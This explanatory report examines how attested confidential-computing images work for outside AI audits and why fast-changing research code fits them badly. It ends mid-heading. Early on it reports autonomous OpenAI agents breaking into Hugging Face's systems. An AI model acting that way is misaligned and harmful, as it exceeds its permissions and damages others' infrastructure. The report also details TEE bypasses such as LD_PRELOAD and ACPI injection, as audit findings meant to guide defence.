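# Attested software images and fast-changing research code in confidential GPU environments

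## What is an attested software image, and why does research code fit it badly?

An attested software image is a package of operating system, libraries and programs whose exact contents someone can check remotely before trusting the computer that runs it. As the computer starts, it takes a fingerprint of the package and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. In AI, this can let outsiders study a model without getting a copy. The owner encrypts the model's weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine how it behaves, and gives the decryption key only to a machine whose fingerprint matches that of software the owner has already accepted.

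The difficulty is that the outsiders bring their own software. Research code (the scripts, notebooks and libraries that a researcher edits during a study) can change many times a day, and any change to the package changes the fingerprint.

### Who is involved, and what each wants to protect

The model owner has the most to lose, because weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Companies also guard the inference code, the program that runs the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that even ordinary access through a programming interface lets people reverse-engineer a model or train a cheaper imitation on its answers. For deeper access, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates permission to read a model's internals as a high risk for theft, and permission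 to change them as the riskiest kind of access overall.

The outside researcher wants exactly those internals. An evaluator may be testing for dangerous capabilities, while an interpretability researcher needs the model's activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, to work out how it arrives at its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading replies. Evaluators also want to keep their test prompts from the model owner, because prompts that leak into a model's training data inflate its later scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of confidentiality on both sides.

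The cloud operator sits between these two. It owns the computers and has full administrative control over them, so both of the others have to worry about what its staff could read. The operator would like to sell to customers who do not trust it. The last party is the chip maker (Intel or AMD for the main processor, NVIDIA for the GPU), which puts a secret into each chip, publishes the certificates used to authenticate it, and has to keep its own signing keys safe. One company can have several of these roles. In the trial that Trask and colleagues describe, Google owned the model and also ran the cloud.

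Without a technical arrangement, access has to be negotiated. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. The benefit of deeper access depends on what one is looking for. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off one response as another. For lie detection, access to a single hidden layer brought most of the benefit, and for measuring unfairness between groups, more data and computing power mattered more than access did.

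Several documents from 2026 call for protected environments to fill this gap, with varying directness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is the most direct. It calls on philanthropists, governments and companies to fund confidential evaluations at scale, but warns that the techniques need large efficiency gains before they suit frontier models. Charnock and colleagues see the same promise but complain of the operational burden, such as the need for all parties to be online at once. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, list protected hardware for weight access among the controls a developer should put in place against theft. Others want the technology for broader reasons. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues had experts rank the field's tasks by importance, and confidential computing for weights, code and data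 came fourth. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), seeks ways to attest the full stack from hardware to weights, though its subject is securing data centres rather than outside access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access to weights, free of technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The regulation does not mention protected hardware, but an environment in which every edit has to wait for the owner's approval could plausibly conflict with that clause.

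### The protected machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. On an ordinary rented server, the operator can read memory through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and manages their memory. In the common kind of TEE that Gloria Z (2026) describes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory, using a key that no software can access. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space, but all the data it handles is encrypted.

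Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, which programmers had to write specially. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, called a confidential VM, and ordinary programs run in it more or less unchanged. This matters for research because hardly anyone would rewrite a standard machine-learning library for one protected study.

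Large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory that the main processor's encryption does not cover. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the GPU starts in a confidential state, encrypts its traffic with the main processor and other GPUs, and produces its own attestation report. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the older H100 encrypts neither its memory nor the direct links between GPUs, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

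The claim that weights are protected inside GPU memory is less settled than it sounds. Asad and Grunseid also make it, but they measured speed and assumed the security, and their list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the links. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scattering the weights around GPU memory to make them harder to steal, warns that someone with physical access can still recover them unencrypted on hardware with confidential mode. An owner would be wise to assume this is possible until someone shows otherwise for the particular chip.

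Running speed, at least, is mostly a solved problem. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai found that in confidential mode on NVIDIA's B200, well-configured inference loses about 1 to 3% of its throughput, and training on eight GPUs loses 10 to 13%. Poorly configured inference lost 30 to 40%. One cause was "eager" execution, in which the main processor submits each small operation to the GPU separately, adding about 12 microseconds each time. Interpretability code often has to run this way because it interrupts the model at a chosen layer to read or alter activations. Its slowdown may well be closer to the 30 to 40% figure, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't measure start-up and attestation time, which recurs whenever the software changes.

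### From launch to decrypted weights

Before anything runs, the parties agree on a software image, and the owner records the measurement it should produce, called the reference value. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or configuration. It is a fixed-length number that anyone can compute from the file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that produces the same number.

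1. The cloud operator starts a confidential VM from the image. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing control to it, and the hardware keeps a record that later software cannot quietly rewrite.

2. The owner sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The processor returns an attestation report, which contains the measurements and the nonce and carries a signature from a key rooted in the chip. In the design that Trask and colleagues use, the report also includes a public key that the environment has just generated. The owner can then open an encrypted connection that ends inside this environment and not in some other machine with a copy of a valid report.

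3. The verifier, who may be the owner or someone the owner trusts, checks the report. The signature must trace back to a certificate from the chip maker, or the "chip" could be a program imitating one. The nonce must be the one just sent, or the operator could replay a report from last week, before tampering with the image. The measurement must equal the reference value. The GPU's report goes through a similar check.

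4. If everything passes, the owner's key server sends the decryption key over the encrypted connection. This is key release.

5. The software inside the confidential VM decrypts the weights, loads them onto the GPU, and the researcher's work can begin.

The check should come before the weights arrive in usable form. Otherwise, Gloria Z points out, they would sit for a while in a machine that nobody had confirmed. For the same reason, the researcher can run this check before sending in secret prompts.

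The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, gives the roles standard names in *RFC 9334*. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict. With protected weights, the model owner is always a relying party and often the verifier too. The IETF draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) uses the nonce to show that the evidence belongs to the current check, which doesn't establish that the software is any good.

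### What happens when one character changes

Suppose the image contains a settings file that holds only the digit 1, which limits the results leaving the environment to 1 megabyte a day. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a number of 64 hexadecimal digits. The table gives the first eight digits for the original file and two edited versions.

| Contents of the file | Hash begins | What the program does |
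|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273 | lets out one megabyte a day |
| 1, followed by a line break | 4355a46b | lets out one megabyte a day |
| 2 | d4735e3a | lets out two megabytes a day |

An owner would not care about the line break but might care very much about the 2. The two edits look equally drastic in the hashes. In both cases, the verifier compares the hash with the reference value, finds a mismatch, and withholds the key. Somebody has to look at the file to find out which change matters. If a system combines many files into one measurement, the verifier cannot even identify which file changed.

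Designers of hash functions avoid giving similar files similar hashes, because a forger could then work towards the right hash through small changes. But this makes the reference value poorly suited to judging edits. It separates software that somebody has examined from all other software, including a copy whose only change is a corrected spelling mistake in a comment.

A matching hash ties the owner to a particular piece of software, but that software may still be insecure. Trask and colleagues give the example of an image with a remote-login service left switched on. The measurement is correct and the signature is genuine, but an administrator can still log in and change the code. The protection therefore depends on someone having read the image before accepting its measurement.

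### What the guarantee rests on

Even a perfect image can be trusted only as far as the chip that attests to it. Gloria Z explains that the maker's certificates are the only evidence that a signature comes from real hardware, so anyone who obtained the signing keys could issue valid reports for any measurement without having a chip. The chip's design and its lowest layers of code are closed, so outsiders cannot check them. Trask and colleagues say that defeating the protection would require the cloud operator and the chip maker to collude against the user. Relying on them not to collude is probably acceptable for two companies trading access to a commercial model, but it is harder to accept between rival states, which is the case that worries Gloria Z.

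Attackers can also bypass these protections. Someone with physical access can tap the connection between processor and memory. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from traces such as timing, and the Foreshadow attack read protected memory by exploiting how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. Vendors patch many such flaws, but new ones keep appearing. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one vendor's description of the hardware as tamper-proof against physical access, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. A TEE makes theft much harder for a curious administrator but offers much less protection against a well-equipped laboratory with physical access to the machine.

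### Software agreed beforehand, research decided afterwards

So far we have assumed that the owner knows which software will run. That is reasonable for a product, because a company can publish an image, let people inspect it and leave it unchanged for weeks. Code for exploratory research changes much more often.

A researcher who wants to know whether a model internally registers that a statement is false might start with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, at layer 20. If the result is weak, they might try layer 12 and find that the probe does suspiciously well, perhaps because it has picked up sentence length. They would then need a new control dataset, a new hook (a short function that intercepts activations as the model runs) to remove the effect of length, and a statistics library that isn't installed. These steps are ordinary, but the researcher could not have predicted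 them at the start of the day. If all the research code sits inside the measured image, each edit produces a measurement for which the owner has no reference value, and the key is not released until someone approves a new one.

Research tools also conflict with attestation. The image Gloria Z recommends contains little beyond a kernel, a start-up program and the application. It omits the package manager, shell and remote login that researchers use all day, because each can alter the software after the hardware has measured it. Notebooks pose the same problem, since they are designed to let users type and run new code after launch.

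An easy way to keep the measurement stable is to measure less. An image that contains a Python interpreter and runs whatever script it receives would produce the same hash even as the scripts changed. The owner would know which interpreter was running but nothing about the scripts that would handle the weights, and a few lines of Python are enough to copy weights into an output file. The protection would have to come from somewhere else, such as strict limits on what can leave the machine. Allowing the code to change therefore gives the owner a less detailed guarantee than fixed software would, and the practical question is how much of that detail can be kept while the code keeps changing.

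The same conflict arises outside TEEs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which relies on networks cut off from the outside world, allows only authorised software in the zones that hold weights, yet it lists interpretability among the work to be done there. Any regime that protects weights by listing the permitted programs will conflict with the work of people who have to write new ones.

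Attested images fit some kinds of research worse than others. A benchmark with fixed prompts and a fixed scoring script can go through the whole sequence once. Researchers can debug the code against a mock model, a stand-in with the same interface as the real one, and then submit the finished version for approval, as the framework of Trask and colleagues allows. Mock models are much less useful for interpretability. A mock model with random weights will expose a crash or a wrongly shaped array, but researchers can't use it to decide which layer to examine next, because that depends on what the real model has learned.

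## Which parts of a research environment does attestation measure?

An edit needs a new approval only if it changes something that the hardware or the start-up software hashes. Altering a kernel setting changes a measurement on any well-built confidential VM. Adding a line to a notebook usually doesn't change any measurement, even though that line can read the weights. For most changes to libraries, containers, settings files and compiled GPU code, the effect on measurements depends on how the machine is configured.

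### From the processor to the kernel

The lowest layer is the processor's firmware, which the chip maker writes and the cloud operator installs. AMD identifies it by version numbers. A security processor on the chip derives its signing key from a built-in secret and those numbers, and AMD's certificate for the key lists the same numbers. Verifiers should check the copy in the certificate. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security company's audit of the service that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, found that the phone app read the version from the attestation report instead, so compromised old firmware could have passed for new. Intel's TDX records a hash of its equivalent, the TDX module, in a field named MRSEAM. When an operator updates either one, the contents of the next report change.

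The next part measured is the virtual firmware, the first code to run inside the confidential VM. The hypervisor loads it into memory, and the hardware hashes that memory before the VM starts. AMD's security processor hashes the layout of the memory pages as well as their contents (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026, *EXIA*). SEV-SNP stores the result as a single launch measurement, and TDX stores its own in a field called MRTD. Both values stay fixed until the VM restarts, and neither the operator nor software inside the VM can change them.

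The kernel, the core of the operating system, loads after that, along with an initial file system (the few files Linux needs to start) and a command line of settings. SEV-SNP has no second slot for these, so the hypervisor usually places their hashes in the initial memory, next to the firmware. The launch measurement then covers the hashes, and the firmware won't start a kernel that doesn't match. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which describes the service that Trail of Bits audited, lists the firmware, kernel, initial file system and command line under the launch measurement.

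TDX can record more because it has four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, to which software can add measurements after launch. RTMR0 usually holds the firmware's settings, and the boot software and kernel go into RTMR1 and RTMR2. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the Greek security company CENSUS tested Google Cloud machines with H100 GPUs. It bundled the kernel, initial file system and command line into one file, and RTMR1 matched the value it had calculated beforehand. RTMR2 stayed at zero because the machine skipped the separate bootloader that would have filled it.

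A virtual TPM can give SEV-SNP similar registers. A TPM is a security chip, common in PCs, that keeps a set of these registers, and a virtual TPM does the same in software. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a virtual TPM that runs inside the confidential VM at a higher privilege level than the operating system, so that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can overwrite a register. If the virtual TPM runs in the operator's hypervisor instead, its registers are only as trustworthy as the operator.

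### How a register records a sequence

A register has a fixed length but has to account for any number of items. It does so with one rule, which engineers call extending:

new register = H(old register || H(new item))

H is the hash function and the two bars mean "joined to". The register starts at zero. After item A it holds H(0 || H(A)). After item B it holds H(H(0 || H(A)) || H(B)), so the final value depends on both items and on their order.

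A toy version that uses arithmetic instead of hashing shows why this works. For each item, it multiplies the old register by 3, adds the item's number, and keeps the last two digits. If the bootloader is 17 and the kernel is 42, loading the bootloader first takes the register from 0 to 17 and then to 3 × 17 + 42 = 93. Loading the kernel first gives 42 and then 3 × 42 + 17 = 143, which is shortened to 43.

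The toy version is also easy to cheat. Someone who loaded a malicious bootloader numbered 20 could still reach 93 by loading an item numbered 33 afterwards, since 3 × 20 + 33 = 93. With a real hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to find such an item. Software can add to the register but can't undo earlier additions. Malicious code that gets in late can stop recording, or record false items from then on, but it can't remove the entry for its own loading, if there was one.

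To interpret the final number, the verifier also needs the event log, which lists the items. The log can be stored in ordinary memory. The verifier repeats the extensions from the start and compares the result with the signed register, and the two will not match if the log has been edited.

### File systems, containers and libraries

The root file system holds most of the operating system and is too big to put in memory at launch. Meta's initial file system contains the root file system's expected hash and checks it before continuing. The launch measurement therefore covers the root file system indirectly, because changing a file requires a new expected hash, which changes the initial file system and thus the launch measurement. Linux's dm-verity does something similar, checking each block of the disk against a tree of hashes as the kernel reads it. Both methods suit a read-only disk. Many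 systems add a writable area on top so that programs can save files, and an administrator inside the VM can put anything there without changing the hash.

Container images, which package an application with its libraries, can go inside the root file system, in which case they are attested in the same way as the rest of it. Meta loads them separately. The attestation agent, a program in the root file system, checks the hashes of the container and its configuration, adds them to a bundle of evidence, and puts the bundle's hash into the report data. This makes up for SEV-SNP's lack of runtime registers, but the record is weaker. The agent writes the report data afresh each time, so an attacker who took over the agent could write whatever values the verifier expects.

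Imamura describes another route, used by the open-source project Confidential Containers. At launch, the operator fills a field of the attestation report (HOST_DATA on AMD, MR_CONFIG_ID on Intel) with the hash of a policy that lists the hashes of permitted container images. Software inside the VM refuses any policy that doesn't match the field and any container that the policy doesn't list. The operator chooses the field's value, but the verifier sees it and can reject it.

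Python libraries usually travel inside the container image. Upgrading PyTorch, the library in which most interpretability code is written, therefore changes the container's hash.

The model weights arrive last, after key release, so no launch measurement covers them unless the image already contains their hash. Meta's agent hashes the model and reports the hash, as it does for other artifacts. The model owner knows its own weights and hardly needs this check, but without it an outside researcher has little evidence that the model under study is the one the owner promised.

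Weight files can also contain code. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp service loaded its models from pickle files, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when loaded, and recommended a format that holds only numbers. Researchers often save probes and intermediate results as pickle files too, so opening these files can run code that nobody hashed as code.

### What the GPU's own report covers

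According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), the H100's attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also contains identifiers for the driver and for the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these identifiers to fetch NVIDIA's reference files and compares each record with them. NVIDIA claims only that this establishes that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware.

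The GPU's attestation report includes the driver's version but does not measure the driver itself. The driver runs on the CPU, in the confidential VM's kernel, and loads firmware onto the GPU. CENSUS points out that the GPU hashes the firmware it receives but cannot check the program that delivered it. A malicious driver could interfere with the set-up of the encrypted link between the CPU and GPU. Evidence for the driver therefore has to come from the CPU side, for instance through dm-verity.

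It also leaves out the researcher's GPU code. A GPU kernel (unrelated to the operating system's kernel) is a small program that the main processor sends to the GPU, for example to multiply two matrices, and one pass through a model launches many of them. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU fetches these kernels in encrypted form from shared memory and decrypts them inside its protected region. The encryption should stop the operator from reading or swapping a kernel in transit, although the team couldn't confirm this by experiment because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed. Either way, the GPU runs the kernels that the confidential VM sends. The 64 records describe the device's state, and running a kernel that copies weights into an output buffer changes none of them.

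So anyone who wants a record of GPU code has to make it on the CPU side, before the code leaves.

### Joining the two reports

Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU do not show that the two chips belong together. CENSUS joined the reports by hand because it found that Intel's combined check didn't work on Google's cloud at the time. The client first uses the CPU report to open an encrypted connection to a server inside the confidential VM, much as an owner does before key release. The server then sends NVIDIA's signed verdict on the GPU over this connection.

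The weak point is the server, which itself creates the nonce for the GPU check. The client has to trust that the server checked the GPU attached to the same machine and not one somewhere else. That trust is reasonable only if the CPU's measurements cover the server's code.

Other designs rely on this dependence openly. Meta's confidential VM checks the GPU during start-up and shuts down if the check fails, so a client that has verified the start-up code can infer that the GPU passed. Gloria Z describes a variant from Tinfoil, a private-inference company, in which a measured boot program fetches the GPU's report and attaches the outcome to the CPU's report. When Trail of Bits examined the WhatsApp service, the service switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked the GPU's report. An insider could have plugged in a device that imitated a protected GPU, logged the data and passed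 the work on to a real GPU in ordinary mode.

### Programs that arrive as text

Hashing works well for a compiled program because the file on disk contains the instructions that will run. The interpreter reads a Python program as text, so a hash of the interpreter doesn't cover the program.

Notebooks are the hardest case. When a researcher runs a cell, the notebook software sends the text to a running Python process, which executes it in memory, so there may be no file to hash. Hashing the saved notebook doesn't help much, since researchers run cells out of order, edit them and delete them. The hash can also change when the same code is rerun, because the saved file includes outputs, and it stays the same when a researcher runs different code without saving.

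Just-in-time compilation produces GPU programs while the research is under way. Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels in Python, and PyTorch's torch.compile function generates such kernels automatically from ordinary model code. The compiled result can depend on the shape of the data and the model of GPU as well as on the source. A freshly compiled kernel needs no hash of its own if the source, the compiler and the settings all have one, because the kernel follows from them. But these tools also save compiled kernels in a cache, and a program that finds a kernel there skips the compiler, so anyone who can write to the cache can choose what runs on the GPU. Meta seems to have anticipated this problem, as its list of separately logged artifacts includes an "LLM runtime kernel cache". Logging the cache works for a product with a settled set of kernels, but if a researcher writes a new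 kernel every hour, the logged cache will be out of date within hours.

Settings can matter as much as code. An environment variable can set where Python looks for libraries or where Triton keeps its cache, and a command-line argument can choose which layer to record or where to send the output. Meta's design measures the kernel's command line at start-up, but the arguments of an ordinary program are not measured by default. A change to those arguments shows up if they are in the container's hashed configuration, but not if someone types them into a terminal.

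For the same reason, the launch measurement does not cover packages installed after start-up. CENSUS's own test machines used a script to install drivers and libraries at first boot. Such scripts are common and convenient, but with them a launch measurement can be correct and still leave out the driver on which the GPU's protection depends.

### Linux's file log and its blind spots

Linux can record what happens after start-up with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files as programs open or execute them. A policy determines which files it hashes. IMA writes each file's path and hash to a log, and extends a register of the virtual TPM or of TDX with each entry. Imamura explains how a verifier can then check the log against its own rules, for example by accepting a range of versions of a program or rejecting a library with a known vulnerability.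 This is much more flexible than checking one hash for a whole image.

It also means more work for the verifier, because programs start in a slightly different order each time. That makes the final register value hard to predict, so the verifier has to judge the entries instead of comparing one number.

How a user starts a script affects what the kernel can measure. Zohar and Sassu's *[PATCH] ima* (2024), a kernel patch, explains the difference. If the user runs a script directly, as ./script.sh, the kernel treats the script as an executable and can hash both it and its interpreter. If the user types sh script.sh, the kernel executes only the interpreter, which then opens the script like any other file. Most people run Python scripts the second way.

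The patch closes part of this gap. An interpreter can now request a kernel check on a file before running it, and IMA hashes the file at that point. But this happens only if the interpreter requests the check, and Zohar's comments in the merged code leave it to the interpreter whether to act on a bad result. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* gives Python on a server as an example of an interpreter that should use the feature, because a Python script there can open arbitrary files and make arbitrary requests to the kernel. A related setting tells interpreters to refuse all interactive commands, which would stop unmeasured notebook cells from running but would also make notebooks unusable.

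A broader policy could log every file that Python reads. This would record scripts and imported libraries, but also datasets, temporary files and saved results, so someone would have to find the relevant entries. A narrower policy that logs only programs and compiled libraries would record part of a newly installed package but miss its Python files. Neither policy would record a notebook cell, or a function that a program assembles as a string and then runs.

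If the script starts after key release, it already has access to the weights by the time the owner sees its log entry. The owner can investigate and refuse the next session, but can't undo the access. Preventing it requires either blocking unapproved files before they run (IMA has a mode for this) or admitting new code only after checking its runtime measurement.

### Unmeasured inputs in WhatsApp's private AI service

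Meta built its WhatsApp service for a few fixed tasks, such as summarising messages, and users cannot submit code to it, so it is a much easier case than a research machine. Even so, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems found before launch, eight of them high-severity. Several came from inputs that could change what the machine did without changing its measurement.

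The clearest example involved environment variables. The operator's machine gave each confidential VM a disk with certificates and settings, and no measurement covered this disk. One file on it set environment variables for a service that ran at start-up. An insider at Meta could have added a line setting LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before the program starts. The same disk could supply the library. A start-up script copied every file ending in .json from a certain folder, regardless of its contents, so it would also have copied a malicious library named evil.json. The library would have run with full administrator rights, and every phone that connected would still have received a valid attestation report.

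Another attack used the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs that the kernel runs as it starts. SEV-SNP's launch measurement didn't include them because they were not in the initial memory. Trail of Bits wrote a table for a made-up device, loaded it through the hypervisor, and confirmed that it wrote a chosen value to a chosen memory address inside the protected VM.

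In a third case, the system measured the files but did not act on the result. The service was supposed to compare certain files with their published hashes before starting. When the auditors altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the main program started anyway because a tool that built the image had skipped the line that made the program depend on the check.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and left eight unfixed that the auditors rated low-severity or informational. The environment file can now contain only harmless characters and no variables like LD_PRELOAD, and a custom bootloader verifies the ACPI tables. Trail of Bits regards the flaws as implementation mistakes rather than faults in the idea of a TEE, which seems fair, but expects other teams to make the same ones.

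A research environment has many more places to make such mistakes. Meta could restrict its settings severely because a fixed service needs few of them, whereas researchers change paths, options and data files all day. The attacker may also be different, because WhatsApp has to guard against Meta's own staff, while a model owner also has to consider the researcher, who has a legitimate reason to supply new inputs. The auditors' advice on testing still applies well. They recommend altering each input on purpose and checking that either the machine does not start or the measurement changes.

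Huang and colleagues go further and measure every input. In their system, a protected component inside the TEE hashes each input to an application in order, and the user later compares the result with a value computed from the inputs they meant to send. This slowed the training of a small GPT-2 language model, with 124 million parameters, by only 0.47%. However, the verifier must know all the inputs. The researcher already does, but the model owner, whose weights are at stake, would have to obtain and review them, and by then the code would have run.

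### What each kind of change alters

The table assumes a read-only root file system whose hash is in the measured start-up files, a container that an agent hashes separately, and IMA set to log executed programs and compiled libraries. "None" means the verifier receives the same values before and after the change.

| Change | Measurement on the CPU side | GPU report |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware | AMD: version numbers and signing key; Intel: MRSEAM for the TDX module | None |
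| Virtual firmware | SEV-SNP launch measurement; TDX MRTD | None |
| Kernel, initial file system or kernel command line | SEV-SNP launch measurement; TDX RTMR1 or RTMR2 | None |
| File in the root file system | Same as for the kernel, through the expected hash | None |
| GPU driver | Same as for the root file system | Driver identifier, and firmware records if the firmware changes |
| Python library in the container image | Container hash, in the report data or through the policy field | None |
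| Package installed after start-up | IMA register for compiled parts; none for Python files | None |
| Script run directly | IMA register | None |
| Script passed to an interpreter | None, unless the interpreter asks for a check or IMA also logs reads | None |
| Notebook cell | None | None |
| New Triton or torch.compile kernel | None for the GPU code itself | None |
| Environment variable or program argument | Container hash if it is in the hashed configuration; otherwise none | None |
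| Model weights | Report data if the agent hashes them; otherwise none | None |

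## How often does research code change, and what does each re-attestation cost in machine time?

The machine time that attestation adds depends on how many edits change a measurement and how long it takes to get the model running again after each one. On an ordinary research machine, a researcher can run most edits within a few seconds because the model stays in GPU memory while the code around it changes. If all the research code is inside the measured image, moving a probe by one layer requires starting a new confidential VM and reloading the weights.

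### Five classes of change

| Class | Example | What restarts on an ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and prompts | Moving a probe from layer 20 to layer 12 | Nothing |
| Scripts and hooks | Fixing a scorer that marks "42." as wrong because it expects "42" | The script |
| Python libraries | Upgrading the inference engine to run a newly released model | The engine, which reloads the weights |
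| Compiled extensions, GPU kernels and drivers | Installing a driver that the new engine needs | Every program that uses the GPU |
| Kernel and firmware | Patching a security hole halfway through an evaluation | The whole machine |

In exploratory work, researchers probably change parameters and scripts many times a day, libraries every few weeks, and drivers or firmware only when they have to.

One decision, such as switching models, can require changes in several classes. GLM-5.1 is a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. To run it, the cloud company Vultr recommends version 0.19.0 or later of the engine vLLM, or a special container image built for version 13 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software. Someone with an older set-up may therefore need a new engine, its compiled kernels, and possibly a new driver.

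Changing the driver is more disruptive than changing a library. Gu and colleagues explain that the driver sends several signed firmware files to the GPU at start-up, and a security processor on the GPU checks the signatures before it runs them. A new driver often comes with new firmware. The GPU then has to initialise again and loses the weights in its memory.

### How fast the tools move

vLLM is a useful case because people already use it for this kind of study. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. It used vllm-lens, an add-on from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations as vLLM runs it.

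In the spring of 2026, vLLM 0.19.0 was recent enough to run GLM-5.1. Asad and Grunseid used versions 0.21.0 and 0.22.0 for their June paper, and vLLM's July post, *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), refers to 0.25.0. The same post cites proposed change number 47,285. GitHub numbers proposals and bug reports in one sequence, so the count of edits is lower, but it is still very high for a single library. PyTorch and the other libraries vLLM depends on have their own release schedules.

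A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark*, describes a build that fixed vLLM to an exact version. The build script then merged in two proposed changes, but their developers had since moved them onto newer code, so the merge silently brought in more than a week of unrelated edits. The new version string contained "dev851", which by the usual convention means 851 commits (recorded sets of edits) since the last tagged release in that copy's history.

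Some of these edits change how a model runs. From version 0.25.0, vLLM uses a rewritten execution path by default for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-5.2, which use only some of their parameters for each token, stay on the old path unless the user changes a setting. An upgrade could therefore make the same research script run the model through different code. Hooks attach to that code, so they are a likely point of failure.

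Even when releases are frequent, a study of one model can stay on one version for weeks, and probably should, because switching versions makes its results harder to compare. Asad and Grunseid collected their data over several weeks on several versions, and they warn that comparisons between their configurations are therefore only rough. New releases matter when a study needs a new model or a bug fix, but most of the daily changes will come from the researcher's own scripts.

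Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, can read an error message, edit the script and run it again almost at once, so the number of edits they make in a day depends largely on how long each run takes. A slow restart therefore holds back an agent more than a person, who can read results while waiting. The calculation below assumes 5, 20 and 50 edits a day, where 50 is high for a person but easy for an agent to reach.

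### One edit in the strictest arrangement

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a guide for companies that serve protected models, describes an arrangement close to the strictest one. The model provider builds one image that contains the inference server, the attestation client, the GPU libraries and little else, with interactive login disabled. After changing any of this software, the provider must record and approve a new measurement before the production keys are released again. A research version would put the probe script and the hooks into the same image.

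Suppose a researcher changes "20" to "12" in that script. The build system makes a new image, someone publishes its reference value, and the whole launch sequence runs again from the start. The machine time for the edit is

T = build + publish + start VM + attest + load weights

where loading includes everything the engine does before it can process its first prompt. The sum leaves out the time that a person takes to approve the new reference value.

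Building the image is quick if the build tool can reuse everything except the changed file, but slow if it has to repackage many gigabytes of libraries. In the service that Tinfoil (2026) describes, the user puts the container image's hash into a configuration file and deploys from there, so publishing can take little machine time. The example below uses guesses of one minute for building and publishing in a good case and five minutes in a bad one.

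The model weights should not be repackaged each time the research code changes. Tinfoil packages them once, as a read-only dm-verity disk with its own root hash, which can take several minutes for a large model. After a code edit, the configuration file still refers to the same root hash, so the disk doesn't need to be rebuilt.

### Starting the VM

Confidential VMs start slowly, and they take longer to start with more memory. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) timed them with 8 to 256 GB. With 8 GB, both AMD's and Intel's versions took a little over 10 seconds. With 256 GB, AMD's took 30.75 seconds and Intel's 24.04, while ordinary VMs of that size took about five. The increase occurs because the host has to separate the guest's memory from its own before launch, which takes longer when there is more of it, and not because more memory is hashed. AMD's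 version had taken only 10 seconds at 256 GB on the previous release of the host's kernel, about a third of the time it took after a routine upgrade.

A VM on a machine with eight large GPUs might have 1 TB of memory. If start time kept growing linearly at the rate seen between 128 and 256 GB, that VM would take about 56 seconds to start on Intel and 94 on AMD. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate test in which measuring the guest's kernel took up to 1.1 seconds, so hashing is a small part of the wait.

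None of these VMs had a GPU, and attaching GPUs to a VM can take far longer than the rest of the boot. Red Hat's *Long Boot Times for VMs with GPUs in OpenShift Container Platform 4.19* reports delays of roughly 10 to 30 minutes. In the forum thread *VM loses console output & slow boot with PCI passthrough*, a user with H200s reports that a VM with four GPUs took more than 30 minutes to boot, but only about five on identical hardware with different host software. These VMs were not confidential, and confidential mode is unlikely to shorten the wait. However, the forum case suggests that much of the delay comes from the host's configuration and that an operator can fix it.

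### Attesting the CPU and GPUs

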